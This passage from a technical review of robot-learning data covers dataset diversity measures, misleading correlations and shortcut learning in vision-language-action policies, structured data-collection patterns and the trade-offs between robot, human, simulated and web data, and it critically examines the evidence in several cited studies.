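If recordings from the same kitchen have similarity 1 and all other pairs have similarity 0, the Vendi score reproduces the 2.6 and 4 above. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves the general form of this result, which connects the score to the effective numbers of species that ecologists use. Unlike plain entropy, the Vendi score can account for kitchens that look alike. If two of four equally represented kitchens have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the score falls from 4 to about 3.3.

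The computation it requires limits its use on large datasets. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that this computation generally grows with the cube of the number of items, and *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) treats more than about 20,000 items as prohibitive for common similarity measures. With cubic growth, the 134,806 demonstrations of ABC-130K would take roughly 300 times as much computation as 20,000. The usual alternative is to score a random sample, but this does not give the score of the whole dataset. A sample's score also tends to rise with its size, so comparing two datasets fairly requires samples of equal size.

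The result depends most on the similarity function. Whoever chooses the function has to decide whether two recordings of the same movement in different light count as similar, and that choice changes the measured variety.

### Three frames from each recording

Xiao and colleagues represent a recording by its first, middle and last frames. They pass these through CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and join the three embeddings into one vector $\mathbf{x}_i$. Their "diversity entropy" is

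$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} K_\sigma(\mathbf{x}_i, \mathbf{x}_j)\Big)$$

where $K_\sigma$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The team reports this figure for 21 robot datasets and concludes that the number of recordings does not by itself determine diversity. The numbers support a weaker claim. The formula cannot exceed $\ln n$, which it reaches when no recording resembles any other, and 18 of the 21 published values lie within 0.1 of that ceiling. Four of them show the range, with the last two columns calculated here from the published values:

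| Dataset | Recordings | Diversity entropy | Ceiling, $\ln n$ | Effective number, $e^{\hat H}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Buds | 50 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 50 |
| NYU Door Opening | 435 | 5.27 | 6.08 | about 194 |
| Bridge | 28,935 | 9.91 | 10.27 | about 20,200 |
| Fractal | 87,212 | 11.37 | 11.38 | about 87,000 |

At the bandwidth the team used, the diversity measure is little more than a count of recordings for most datasets. Austin Buds has the lowest diversity in the study, even though each of its 50 recordings counts as entirely distinct. NYU Door Opening is an exception, since its 435 recordings are equivalent to about 194 distinct ones. A larger bandwidth would treat more recordings as alike and might separate the other datasets better.

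Xiao and colleagues also propose a measure of "learnability", meant to predict how much a model will gain from a dataset. For each task $t$ it combines two quantities that pull in opposite directions:

$$L_t = R_t^{\beta}\, E_t^{1-\beta}$$

$E_t$ measures how easy the recordings are to memorise, and rises when they are short and alike. $R_t$ measures how much a model could learn from them about the general pattern, and rises with the number of recordings, the distance between them and the number of directions in which they vary. The team set $\beta$ to 0.5, then adjusted for each task's share of the data and for similar tasks in the same dataset. These adjustments hardly changed the results.

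To test the predictions, the team fine-tuned OpenVLA on five simulated datasets and measured the rise in success on each task. Across all 60 results, the rank correlation between predicted learnability and the rise in success was 0.80. Within single datasets it ranged from 0.26 to 0.76, so some of the overall correlation comes from differences between datasets rather than between the tasks in them. On a real robot arm, 50 varied demonstrations of picking up a red cube raised success by 26 percentage points, and 50 repetitive ones raised it by 18. The predicted scores, 0.165 and 0.158 respectively, ranked the two datasets correctly, but a random guess would do so half the time.

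Three frames cannot show what happened between them. If an operator knocks over a glass on the way to the rack and sets it upright again, the frames may look the same as those from a recording without the mistake.

### Entropy of whole trajectories

Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, compare complete trajectories. They treat each demonstration as a path $x$ through a space whose coordinates are the image embedding, the state of the robot and its actions. Then they compute the path's signature, a list of integrals that describes its shape:

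$$\varphi(x) = \Big(1,\ \int dx_{u_1},\ \int_{u_1<u_2} dx_{u_1} \otimes dx_{u_2},\ \dots\Big)$$

The single integrals give the total change in each coordinate, and the double integrals depend on the order of the changes. Suppose one operator lifts a plate by one unit and then moves it one unit sideways, while another moves it sideways first. Both make the same total changes, but the double integral for "up, then sideways" is 1 for the operator who lifts first and 0 for the other. The signature can therefore distinguish a plate that passes over the glasses from one that goes through them. Speed does not affect the signature, so it cannot distinguish a hurried demonstration from a careful one along the same path.

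The similarity of two demonstrations is the inner product of their signatures, scaled so that each has similarity 1 with itself. The entropy of the resulting matrix is

$$H_{\text{sig}} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

and its exponential is a Vendi score. FAKTUAL, the team's program for choosing training data, looks for a subset of a given size with the highest entropy. Finding the best one exactly is impractical, so such programs typically add demonstrations one at a time, picking whichever raises the entropy most. FAKTUAL selects part of the subset by a related measure that favours unusual demonstrations.

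Across subsets, entropy and success had correlations of 0.74 to 1.00. The subsets differed in size, which probably explains part of the correlation, since larger subsets tend to have both higher entropy and better policies. The comparison with random subsets of the same size is more informative, and its results are mixed. On a simulated task with a can, the FAKTUAL subsets produced better policies at every size. On another task, Square, there was little difference at small sizes. On Transport, a harder task, FAKTUAL matched random selection or did slightly worse at small sizes. The results tended in its favour as the subsets grew, but the team says only that it may eventually overtake random selection. In three of four tasks on a real arm, the policy trained on the selected subset beat the one trained on all the demonstrations. Sirigiri and colleagues took the best of 20 checkpoints each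 time, which inflates all the scores and makes small differences hard to trust.

The results again depended on the similarity function. When the team replaced the signature with another established way of comparing sequences, the chosen subsets did no better than random ones. FAKTUAL also failed to distinguish between five kinds of lighting in a drawer-opening task, a difference that matters in a kitchen. The team suspects that the image embeddings don't capture overall brightness. In a marker task, however, FAKTUAL evened out a set of starting positions that had more on the left than on the right.

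FAKTUAL cannot recognise a bad demonstration, and may favour a clumsy one because it is unusual. All the demonstrations in these tests were successful. Methods that assess demonstrations by their quality or by rollout results mostly did better, but needed more resources.

### The shape of the path, and an inverted U

Part of the variety that FAKTUAL measures comes from objects being in different places. *Geometric Entropy* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to isolate the variety that comes from the demonstrator's choice of route. It keeps only the stretches in which the gripper moves through free space and reduces each to 50 evenly spaced points. It then shifts, rotates and scales the stretches so that they all end at the same target and have the same length from start to end. Two straight reaches to plates at opposite ends of a table are then identical, but a straight reach still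 differs from a curved one.

With $\lambda_j$ now the variances of these paths along their independent directions of variation, and $p_j = \lambda_j / \sum_k \lambda_k$,

$$H_G = \ln d_{\text{eff}} + \ln \sum_j \lambda_j, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

$d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of ways in which the paths vary, and the sum of variances measures how far apart they lie. In the researchers' tests, the figure settled after 50 to 100 successful trajectories, so a team collecting data can check it early. Simpler statistics on the same paths, such as the average variance, did not distinguish some datasets that the researchers had deliberately made different.

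The demonstrations were generated in simulation and varied by making the arm pass through a point on a circle above its target before reaching it. A larger circle gave more varied approaches, unless the arm always used the same point. For stacking cubes, $H_G$ was 2.90 with no circle and 3.67 with the largest one, so the product of $d_{\text{eff}}$ and the total variance roughly doubled. With the largest circle and a single fixed point, $H_G$ was 3.00.

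The team then trained Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise step by step, on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations at each level of variety. Success rose with $H_G$ and then fell. With more demonstrations, success peaked at lower variety. When they fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA pretrained on large amounts of robot data, success on cube stacking fell more or less steadily as variety increased. They also tested ACT on real robots, using 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety. Success at stacking cubes rose and then fell, with a peak at an $H_G$ near 3.3, while success at opening a drawer and at placing a toy in a basket only declined as variety increased.

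Luo and colleagues explain the pattern by "task mastery", meaning how well a learner already handles the task because of its pretraining, the amount of data or the ease of the task. The better it handles the task, the less it gains from extra routes, but the routes still conflict. The explanation fits the results, but the team proposed it afterwards. It would be more convincing if someone predicted the peak for a new task, perhaps from the proxy the team suggests, the success rate after training on demonstrations with little variety.

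Geometric Entropy uses only the gripper's position in free space. A different kitchen affects the measure only if the arm moves differently, and the measure excludes anything that happens during contact, such as working a plate into a crowded rack.

### One starting scene or the whole dataset

In *DiscoDemo*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the Vendi score to separate variety of route from variety of situation. They compared seven programs that generate demonstrations in simulation: a motion planner, two that adapt human demonstrations, and four that use reinforcement learning, in which a program finds its own way to do a task by trial and error. Each program supplied 3,000 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks, and the team fine-tuned π0.5 on every dataset.

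They computed one Vendi score from rollouts that all began in the same scene, which shows how many ways a program solves one case. They computed another from samples of the whole dataset, in which starting positions also vary. Similarity depended on how the object and the gripper moved, so lighting and background had no influence. The rank correlations with the success of the trained policy were:

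| Task | Score over the whole dataset | Score from one starting scene |
|---|---|---|
| Banana into bowl | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Inserting a round peg | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inserting a second type of peg | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Average of the tasks | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The score over the whole dataset did at least as well on every task. With seven programs, though, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the ten are. In cube stacking, a program that perturbs human demonstrations scored higher than DiscoDemo on both measures, but its policy succeeded in 42% of simulated trials, compared with 57% for DiscoDemo's.

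Park and colleagues call the score over the whole dataset "coverage", but it isn't measured against a target, so in the terms used here it is diversity. Diversity and coverage are nearly the same in this experiment because the team drew the starting positions for training and testing from the same distribution. But a dataset full of starting positions that never occur in use could score just as high.

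DiscoDemo, which rewards a program for finding different solutions as long as they succeed, provides a more controlled result. The same program without that reward was the strongest alternative on average. Training on its data led to 40% success in simulation and 39% on a real robot, compared with 62% and 78% with the reward. The real-robot figures come from 20 trials per task and one training run. Increasing the reward further made the solutions more varied, but average success peaked at an intermediate setting and then fell, which Park and colleagues attribute to programs becoming less reliable at the task.

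### When variety fills gaps and when it conflicts

Two of these studies contradict each other. Both teams fine-tuned π0.5 to stack cubes in simulation. More varied routes lowered the success rate in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but the reward for variety raised it from 29% to 57% in Park and colleagues' experiment.

A standard identity helps to locate the disagreement. With $O$ for what the policy observes and $A$ for what the demonstrator does,

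$$H(O, A) = H(O) + H(A \mid O)$$

The variety of a dataset is the variety of its situations, $H(O)$, plus the variety of actions within a given situation, $H(A \mid O)$. Adding new situations fills gaps in coverage, but adding different actions for the same situation leaves it unclear which one the policy should take.

Suppose a glass stands between the gripper and a plate, and operators go left of the glass half the time and right half the time. That adds one bit to $H(A \mid O)$. A policy trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the two routes, which leads into the glass. Policies like Diffusion Policy can represent both routes, but a policy with no memory of earlier frames might choose left in one action chunk and right in the next. Moving the plate also changes how the operators act, but the camera shows where the plate is, so the policy can learn which movement goes with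 which position.

The split isn't clean, because different routes lead through different states. Once the gripper is well to the left of the glass, it observes something that no recording of the right-hand route contains, and a policy that drifts there has an example to follow. Extra routes therefore add conflict where they divide and coverage after that. (They also add transitions between states, which matter for recovery.)

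That may be why the two experiments had different results. Without the reward for variety, Park and colleagues' program kept to a few fast solutions, and a policy trained on them had little data to guide it when it strayed, so adding other routes filled a large gap. Luo and colleagues started from ordinary planned motions, and π0.5 may have needed little more than those. The teams also used different simulators and changed variety by different means, and neither ran a test that would decide between these explanations. DiscoDemo's data must contain the conflict, since the policy couldn't observe which solution the generating program had selected.

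Studies also disagree about small datasets. According to the mastery account, variety should help most when a learner has few demonstrations of a hard task. But Sirigiri and colleagues found that choosing the most varied demonstrations could do harm in that case, and they think a hard task needs several similar examples of each movement before variety is useful. Both may be right if a moderate amount of variety is best and a program that maximises entropy selects more than that. They also measured different things, since FAKTUAL's entropy includes object positions and $H_G$ removes them.

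For the table-clearing robot, the evidence favours varying what the cameras can see, such as the dishes, their positions and the state of the rack, over letting operators each use their own style. This evidence is strongest when a small dataset is used to post-train a pretrained model, where Luo and colleagues found that varying the route only reduced performance. Operators can still record both ways round the glass if they follow a rule that the policy can learn from the image, such as passing on the side with more room. $H(A \mid O)$ at the glass then falls from one bit to nearly zero.

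### What no measure combines

Sirigiri and colleagues conjecture that a general measure of how good a robot dataset is would have to combine the quality of the demonstrations, their density around the relevant movements, and their diversity. No existing measure combines all three, and they point out that nobody has a reliable definition of quality. The learnability score comes closest to weighing repetition against variety, but it fixes the balance in advance at $\beta = 0.5$. The results for Geometric Entropy suggest that the right balance instead depends on the task, the amount of data, and the model's pretraining.

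Even all three together would not account for the target. The nearest-example distance does, but it ignores quality and density, so a single clumsy demonstration close to the target is enough to make the distance small.

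## Finding and breaking misleading correlations in the data

A policy can learn the wrong rule even from a dataset that contains every value of every factor. This happens when certain values nearly always occur together, because the policy can then base its action on either one. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't the reason that action is right.

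### When two factors share information

Suppose a blue cup and a white cup stand side by side. In half the recordings, the robot is told to pick up the blue cup, and a camera on the left films it. In the other half, it is told to pick up the white cup, and a camera on the right films it. A policy that follows the instruction fits this data perfectly, but so does one that ignores the instruction and takes the blue cup when the view is from the left and the white cup when it is from the right. The two policies have the same training loss, and they differ only when someone asks for the white cup with the left camera filming or the blue cup with the right camera filming.

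Mutual information measures how closely two factors $u$ and $v$ are linked:

$$I(u, v) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v) \log_2 \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

It is zero if the factors are independent. Here each of the two combinations has a probability of 0.5, where independence would give 0.25, so the camera position and the cup colour share $2 \times 0.5 \times \log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If 20% of the recordings cross the pairs, with 10% for each new combination, the figure falls to

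$$2 \times 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

and a policy that relies on the camera position is wrong in a fifth of the training recordings.

A dataset can have full pairwise coverage and still contain a misleading correlation. When two factors each take two values and almost always appear in the same two combinations, adding one recording of each missing combination is enough to cover all four pairs. If those two recordings are among a thousand, the factors still share 0.98 bits of mutual information, out of a maximum of 1.

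A team with labelled recordings can calculate the figure for every pair of factors, which means 28 pairs for the table-clearing robot. Small samples exaggerate it, so two independent factors with four values each will appear to share about 0.06 bits in 100 recordings. A real link can be harmless if it also holds when the robot is in use. For example, breakfast bowls and low morning sun occur together in homes too. The pairs to worry about are those linked more strongly in the data than in use.

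### The separate parts of Open X-Embodiment

Pooling datasets can create a correlation that none of them has on its own. Each laboratory tends to have its own robot, camera position and tasks, so the look of an image identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied this in 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment used to train several well-known policies.

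They turned the first image of each recording into a list of features and measured the similarity of two images $a$ and $b$ as $e^{-t\|a-b\|^2}$, the same kind of similarity as in diversity entropy. Variety within a sub-dataset $D_i$, and separation between $m$ sub-datasets, are then inverse average similarities:

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{a,b \sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|a-b\|^2}\big]}, \qquad S_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim D_i,\, b \sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\|a-b\|^2}\big]}$$

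With a larger $t$, only close matches count. Separation divided by variety measures how fragmented the collection is, and this ratio is highest when the sub-datasets are tight clusters far apart.

By these measures, the sub-datasets had far less variety than common image datasets, and even DROID fell short by several orders of magnitude. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since recordings of indoor tabletops will always look more alike than photographs from the web. The lack of overlap between sub-datasets is more worrying. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of pairs of sub-datasets shared any tasks.

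Some sub-datasets were fragmented internally, so the surroundings predicted the task. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved about the room, and the task changed at the same time as the background. One from Carnegie Mellon had separate scenes, each with its own tasks. A team that records all its plates in the morning and all its glasses in the afternoon creates the same problem, because the lighting then predicts the object.

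Xing and colleagues also calculated how much information such a structure creates. If two sub-datasets of equal size have no tasks or camera positions in common, and task and camera position are independent within each, then task and camera position share exactly 1 bit of information in the pooled data. This holds however varied each half is, because the camera position identifies the half but gives no further information about the task. That bit is less useful to the policy when each half contains more tasks. With one task per half, the camera position determines the task, but with four equally common tasks per half, it only narrows eight tasks down to four, and the policy still needs the instruction to choose among them.

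The paper also gives an upper bound on the link, relative to the factors' total variety, but the bound fails in a simple case. It falls to zero once both halves of the data contain all the same values. Suppose the halves come from two kitchens, and the cup and the camera vary independently within each. In the first kitchen, 90% of the recordings show the blue cup and 90% come from the left camera, while in the second, both figures are 10%. Every combination occurs in both kitchens, so the bound is zero, yet the cup and the camera share 0.32 bits of information in the pooled data. To remove the link, the values have to occur in similar proportions in both kitchens.

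### Experiments with deliberately linked data

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, where a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate from various starting positions. They built two sub-datasets, each with its own bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, and then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When the two sub-datasets were narrow and far apart, the policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the range of camera angles within each sub-dataset, or bringing the two ranges closer together, allowed all three models tested to succeed some of the time, including π0, the pretrained predecessor of π0.5. The team chose the ranges to find the point where behaviour changes, so the results don't show how often ordinary data is narrow and separated enough to cause this failure.

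The policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. A policy can therefore improve while its success rate stays at zero. It can also reach a high success rate by using a shortcut if the test has the same misleading correlations as the training data. *PerturBot* (2026) makes the more general point that success alone cannot show whether a policy uses the evidence relevant to its task.

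Extra variety also reduced success in one experiment. The team raised the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. When the pairings of task and angle were swapped, success dropped to zero for MiniVLA, a small VLA, because each angle now identified a single task.

In a real-robot test, the researchers fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the pairings and ran ten trials of each. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none.

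| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag from one camera only | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though no recording showed the tissue bag from the right. If the third object makes up half the recordings from each camera, the mutual information between object and camera position falls from 1 bit to 0.5 bits. The experiment had no control that added the same number of recordings of the original bags, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

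The team also tried cutting objects out of images and pasting in others. In a set-up with a banana and a watermelon, this lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. Editing images requires no robot time, but it doesn't change the recorded actions. Pasting a mug over a plate would teach the robot to grasp mugs as if they were plates, so the method suits objects that need much the same movement.

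### Data that makes the instruction unnecessary

A policy can also learn to infer the task from the scene instead of the instruction. If every recording with an open cabinet shows someone closing it, the words "close the cabinet" add no information. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy can do without this information by training a VLA without instructions and measuring its success rate in simulation.

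| Test | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is the only one of the four LIBERO sets that pairs the same scene with several tasks. In the other three, a policy can infer the task from the image, so a good score is weak evidence that it follows instructions.

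Lian and colleagues then trained policies with and without instructions on two real-robot datasets, Bridge V2 and Fractal. The action loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The team calls these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the policy with instructions had an average success rate of 55.2%.

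This experiment shows that a policy can fit robot data fairly well without instructions and still be useless in a new setting. Because that policy never received instructions, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary VLAs ignore theirs, but other tests suggest that they partly do. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in simulation, and all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained models an empty instruction. All six moved the robot in every episode, and five often completed a task nobody had requested. For two of the models, the instruction determined which task the robot carried out but not whether it started moving.

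Lian and colleagues explain the problem with a bound. With $\ell$ for the instruction, $a$ for the action and $v$ for the image,

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

so if the image determines the instruction, the right side is zero and the instruction can't add any information about the action. For the table-clearing robot, the four instructions in the earlier list have an entropy of 1.65 bits if they vary independently of the scene. But three of them ask for the same movements, and only "leave the glasses", at 5% of use, changes what the robot should do. The instruction can then add at most 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores it is wrong at most one time in twenty. The team would need to record "leave the glasses" far more often than it occurs in use, on the same tables that other recordings show being cleared completely.

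Lian and colleagues also recommend collecting ambiguous scenes, which they consider the fundamental solution. For existing data, they propose a training method that rewards actions that make the instruction easier to infer than it is from the image alone. The method raised the average score in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.

### L, stair and diagonal collection

Recording every combination would break all these links, but there are too many combinations for this to be practical. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns of combinations that include every value with few changes to the scene. The patterns are shown here for four object types and four table heights, with a dot for each combination to record.

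```
             L            Stair         Diagonal
plate     ● ● ● ●        ● · · ·        ● · · ·
bowl      ● · · ·        ● ● · ·        · ● · ·
glass     ● · · ·        · ● ● ·        · · ● ·
cutlery   ● · · ·        · · ● ●        · · · ●
height    1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4        1 2 3 4
```

In the L pattern, the operator varies one factor at a time and keeps the others at their standard values. In the stair pattern, the operator also changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes. In the diagonal pattern, the operator changes every factor at once. Each pattern takes six changes after the first arrangement if the operator follows a sensible order, while covering all 16 combinations takes 15.

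The savings grow with the number of factors. For the eight factors of the table-clearing robot, the L and stair patterns each take 25 arrangements and cover 196 of the 448 pairs. A few dozen arrangements could cover all 448, but each new arrangement would require changing about six factors instead of one. The number of changes is only a rough measure of effort, since swapping a bowl takes seconds, while changing the countertop may mean moving to another kitchen.

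Gao, Xie and colleagues first compared the three patterns in simulation, with ten values per factor. When two factors varied, policies trained on data from any of the patterns, which took 20 changes to collect, succeeded nearly as often as policies trained on all combinations, which took 100. All three patterns generally did better than picking combinations at random. When five factors varied, only the stair pattern clearly beat random collection, and only policies trained on its data improved much when the number of demonstrations rose from 500 to 1,000.

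For the real-robot tests, the task was to put a fork in a container in an office kitchen, and the team varied five factors with four values each. They recorded ten demonstrations of each of 16 arrangements, following the L or the stair pattern, and another 160 of a single arrangement. Then they moved the robot to two new kitchens:

| Data from the first kitchen | Co-training with Bridge V2 | Pretraining on Bridge V2 only | No other data |
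|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31/40 | 21/40 | 0/40 |
| L | 24/40 | 15/40 | 11/40 |
| One arrangement | 1/40 | 0/40 | not tested |

Varied recordings and earlier robot data both mattered, and keeping the earlier data in the mix during the final training helped. The team didn't try random collection on the real robot, so these results support planned variation over no variation, but not over arrangements picked at random.

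The patterns also create correlations between object and height. With equal numbers of recordings for each dot, the mutual information between the two is 0.52 bits in the L pattern, 1.09 in the stair and 2 in the diagonal, where each height identifies one object. Mutual information alone doesn't rank the patterns, since the stair did better than the L. The stair may have benefited from including pairs of unusual values, such as a glass at height 3, which the L lacks.

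The diagonal worked well for pairs of factors in Gao, Xie and colleagues' simulation. Xing and colleagues used the same structure when they gave each of ten tasks its own camera angle, which reduced success to zero. In their experiment, however, each bowl position also had its own instruction, so a policy could use the camera angle instead of the words. The policies and simulators also differed, and nobody has tested which difference matters. Until someone does, it seems unwise to use the diagonal for a factor that could identify the task.

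Planned variation can also introduce new shortcuts. Gao, Xie and colleagues tested policies with unfamiliar objects around the fork, a factor they hadn't varied in the training data. Without earlier robot data from Bridge V2, the policies trained on the L and stair data each succeeded in 9 of 15 trials, while the one trained on a single arrangement succeeded in all 15. The researchers suspect that the varied data contained accidental correlations. When Bridge V2 was included, all the policies succeeded in every trial.

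### Collecting more where the policy ignores a factor

All three patterns treat factors alike, but policies respond to some parts of an instruction more than others. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, measured this by creating a shortcut on purpose. They trained a policy on data in which each value of one factor went with a single value of another, so that all blue objects were stars and all red ones were cups. Then they asked for a blue cup in a scene containing only a blue star and a red cup. Reaching for the star means that the policy followed the colour, and reaching for the cup means that it followed the object type. With $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the number of rollouts that followed each factor, the Factor Dominance Rate is

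$$\text{FDR} = \frac{N_1 - N_2}{N_1 + N_2}$$

In the test of colour against object type, π0.5 had a rate of 57%, so it followed the colour in about 79% of the rollouts that counted. When one of the factors was an action, such as pushing or lifting, the scene contained the requested object, and the researchers checked whether the robot made the wrong movement or chose the wrong object. A vision-language model classified the videos and agreed with people on 88.7% of a sample of 80.

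Qi and colleagues tested six policies on ten pairs of factors and ranked the factors by how many others each one dominated. The usual order, from most to least dominant, was colour, object type, position, action and size. The most reliable parts of this ranking are colour at the top and size near the bottom. The team treated differences above 5 points as real, but with 400 rollouts per pair, the standard error is about 5 points. For five of the six policies, colour and action were within 7 points of each other.

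Their collection pattern, called V, adds recordings for the factors that policies tend to neglect. In this grid the rows are cup colours and the columns are actions:

```
blue      ● · · ·
red       ● ● · ·
green     ● ● ● ·
pink      ● · ● ●
action    1 2 3 4
```

The V pattern is the stair plus the rest of the first column, where the neglected factor, the action, stays the same while the colour varies. Because the robot performs action 1 on cups of every colour, colour predicts the action less well than in the stair. The mutual information between action and colour is 0.56 bits, about half that of the stair. For more than two factors, the main text describes adding a column for each neglected factor, but the pseudocode varies every factor in turn, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them.

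The team compared V with L and random collection on a real arm, in three tasks with 16 instructions each. The policy was GR00T N1.7, and each percentage comes from 48 rollouts.

| Task and number of demonstrations | L | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buns into steamer baskets, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Buns into steamer baskets, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Sauces onto a pizza, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
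| Actions with cups, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

V scored 29 points higher than L on average and 16 points higher than random collection. Random collection also beat L in all four comparisons, which is evidence against using L for the parts of an instruction. With 100 bun demonstrations, V beat a policy trained on all 16 combinations, probably because splitting the same number of demonstrations among 16 combinations left too few examples of each. The rollouts included instructions from the training data, so the scores reflect both memorization and recombination.

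V usually did better in simulation too, by 10 points for colour with object type, 7 for colour with position and 14 for position with size. The advantage disappeared when size varied with colour or the action. In one test of action with size, π0.5 succeeded 51% of the time after V collection and 68% after random collection. Choosing the column by measured bias therefore helps only some of the time with size, the most neglected factor. Qi and colleagues also didn't compare V with the stair pattern, so we don't know whether the extra column improves on the stair.

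### When policies fail to recombine what they have learned

All these patterns leave out most combinations, on the assumption that a policy can combine values it has learned separately. Gao, Xie and colleagues tested this with the fork. They trained a policy on the L data and Bridge V2, then tested it on pairs of unusual values that had not appeared together in its training data. It succeeded in 59 of 90 trials, compared with 28 for a policy trained without Bridge V2.

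The result depended strongly on which two factors were combined. Table height combined well with fork type (8 of 9) but poorly with fork position (2 of 9). Fork position and table height both change the path to the fork, so a new combination of the two required a grasp that no recording contained. Recombination generally worked best when at least one factor changed only the appearance of the scene. It failed completely across tasks. When the training data was varied for putting the fork in the container but not for taking it out, the robot couldn't take the fork out under conditions covered only in the data for putting it in.

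A policy can fail on new combinations of familiar elements even when it has learned the necessary movements. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, to pick up objects from five regions of a table, with each object appearing in only three of them. Success fell from 44% on the familiar pairings to 0% on the others, where the arm no longer reliably approached the right object. In *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), a fine-tuned π0.5 had learned to pick up a wine bottle and to put things on a stove. When told to put the bottle on the stove, it picked up the bottle but put it on the rack, as in its demonstrations.

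Recombining steps can be difficult too. *APT* (2026) found that π0.5 could do two tasks more than 80% of the time when given the instructions separately. When both instructions were in one prompt, it typically kept putting objects in the first task's storage box and never moved on to the second task.

The cause of a failure matters to anyone buying data, because a policy that lacks a movement needs new demonstrations, while one that chooses the wrong target might not. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved success on new combinations by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real robot by guiding policies towards what the instruction refers to. Gains this large suggest that some policies had the necessary movements but directed them at the wrong place. These are the largest gains the paper reports, though, and other combinations may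 still need new demonstrations.

For the table-clearing robot, this evidence supports different patterns for different factors. Lighting and table surface can follow the stair pattern, preferably with co-training on earlier robot data. Dish position and table height need recordings of many more of their 16 combinations. Dish type and rack state also need more of their combinations recorded, because placing a bowl in a nearly full rack requires its own movement. Instructions that change what the robot should do need to appear in the same scenes as those that don't. The team can check these choices early by leaving a few combinations out of the first batch and testing the robot on them. If the robot reaches for the right dish but fails to grasp it, the missing combination needs demonstrations. If it reaches for the wrong dish, the team should first look for a factor that predicted the choice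 of dish in training.

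## Choosing between robot, human, simulated and web data

A collection plan lists the combinations to record, but not all the recordings have to come from the robot. A person with a head camera can film many kitchens in the time it takes to move a two-armed robot into one. The film will show the dishes, tables and lighting, but not how hard the robot's gripper should hold a plate while sliding it between two others. Which source to pay for depends on whether the training data lacks a view, a movement or the meaning of an instruction.

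### What each source records and leaves out

Recordings from a remote-controlled robot match the inputs and outputs the policy will have more closely than any other data source, but each hour of recording requires an operator, a robot and space for the robot.

The control device also matters. *HumDex* (Heng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of controlling a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. One used a headset whose cameras track the operator's hands, and the other used motion sensors on the body and in gloves. On four tasks that operators could do with either, 60 attempts took an average of 60 minutes with the headset and 44 with the sensors. Policies trained on the headset recordings succeeded in 57.5% of trials, and those trained on the sensor recordings succeeded in 80.0%. Part of that difference may come from the number of usable recordings, since 75% of the headset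 attempts succeeded, compared with 92% of the sensor attempts. In a fifth task, the robot had to pull the trigger of a barcode scanner. The scanner hid the operator's fingers from the headset and all 60 attempts failed, which shows that equipment can create a coverage gap that more hours of collection would not fill.

Handheld grippers with sensors record the gripper's path, how far it opens and a view of the work. People can use them in homes, shops and workshops without a robot. The recordings don't include a robot arm, so they may show the gripper turning in ways that the robot's joints can't follow.

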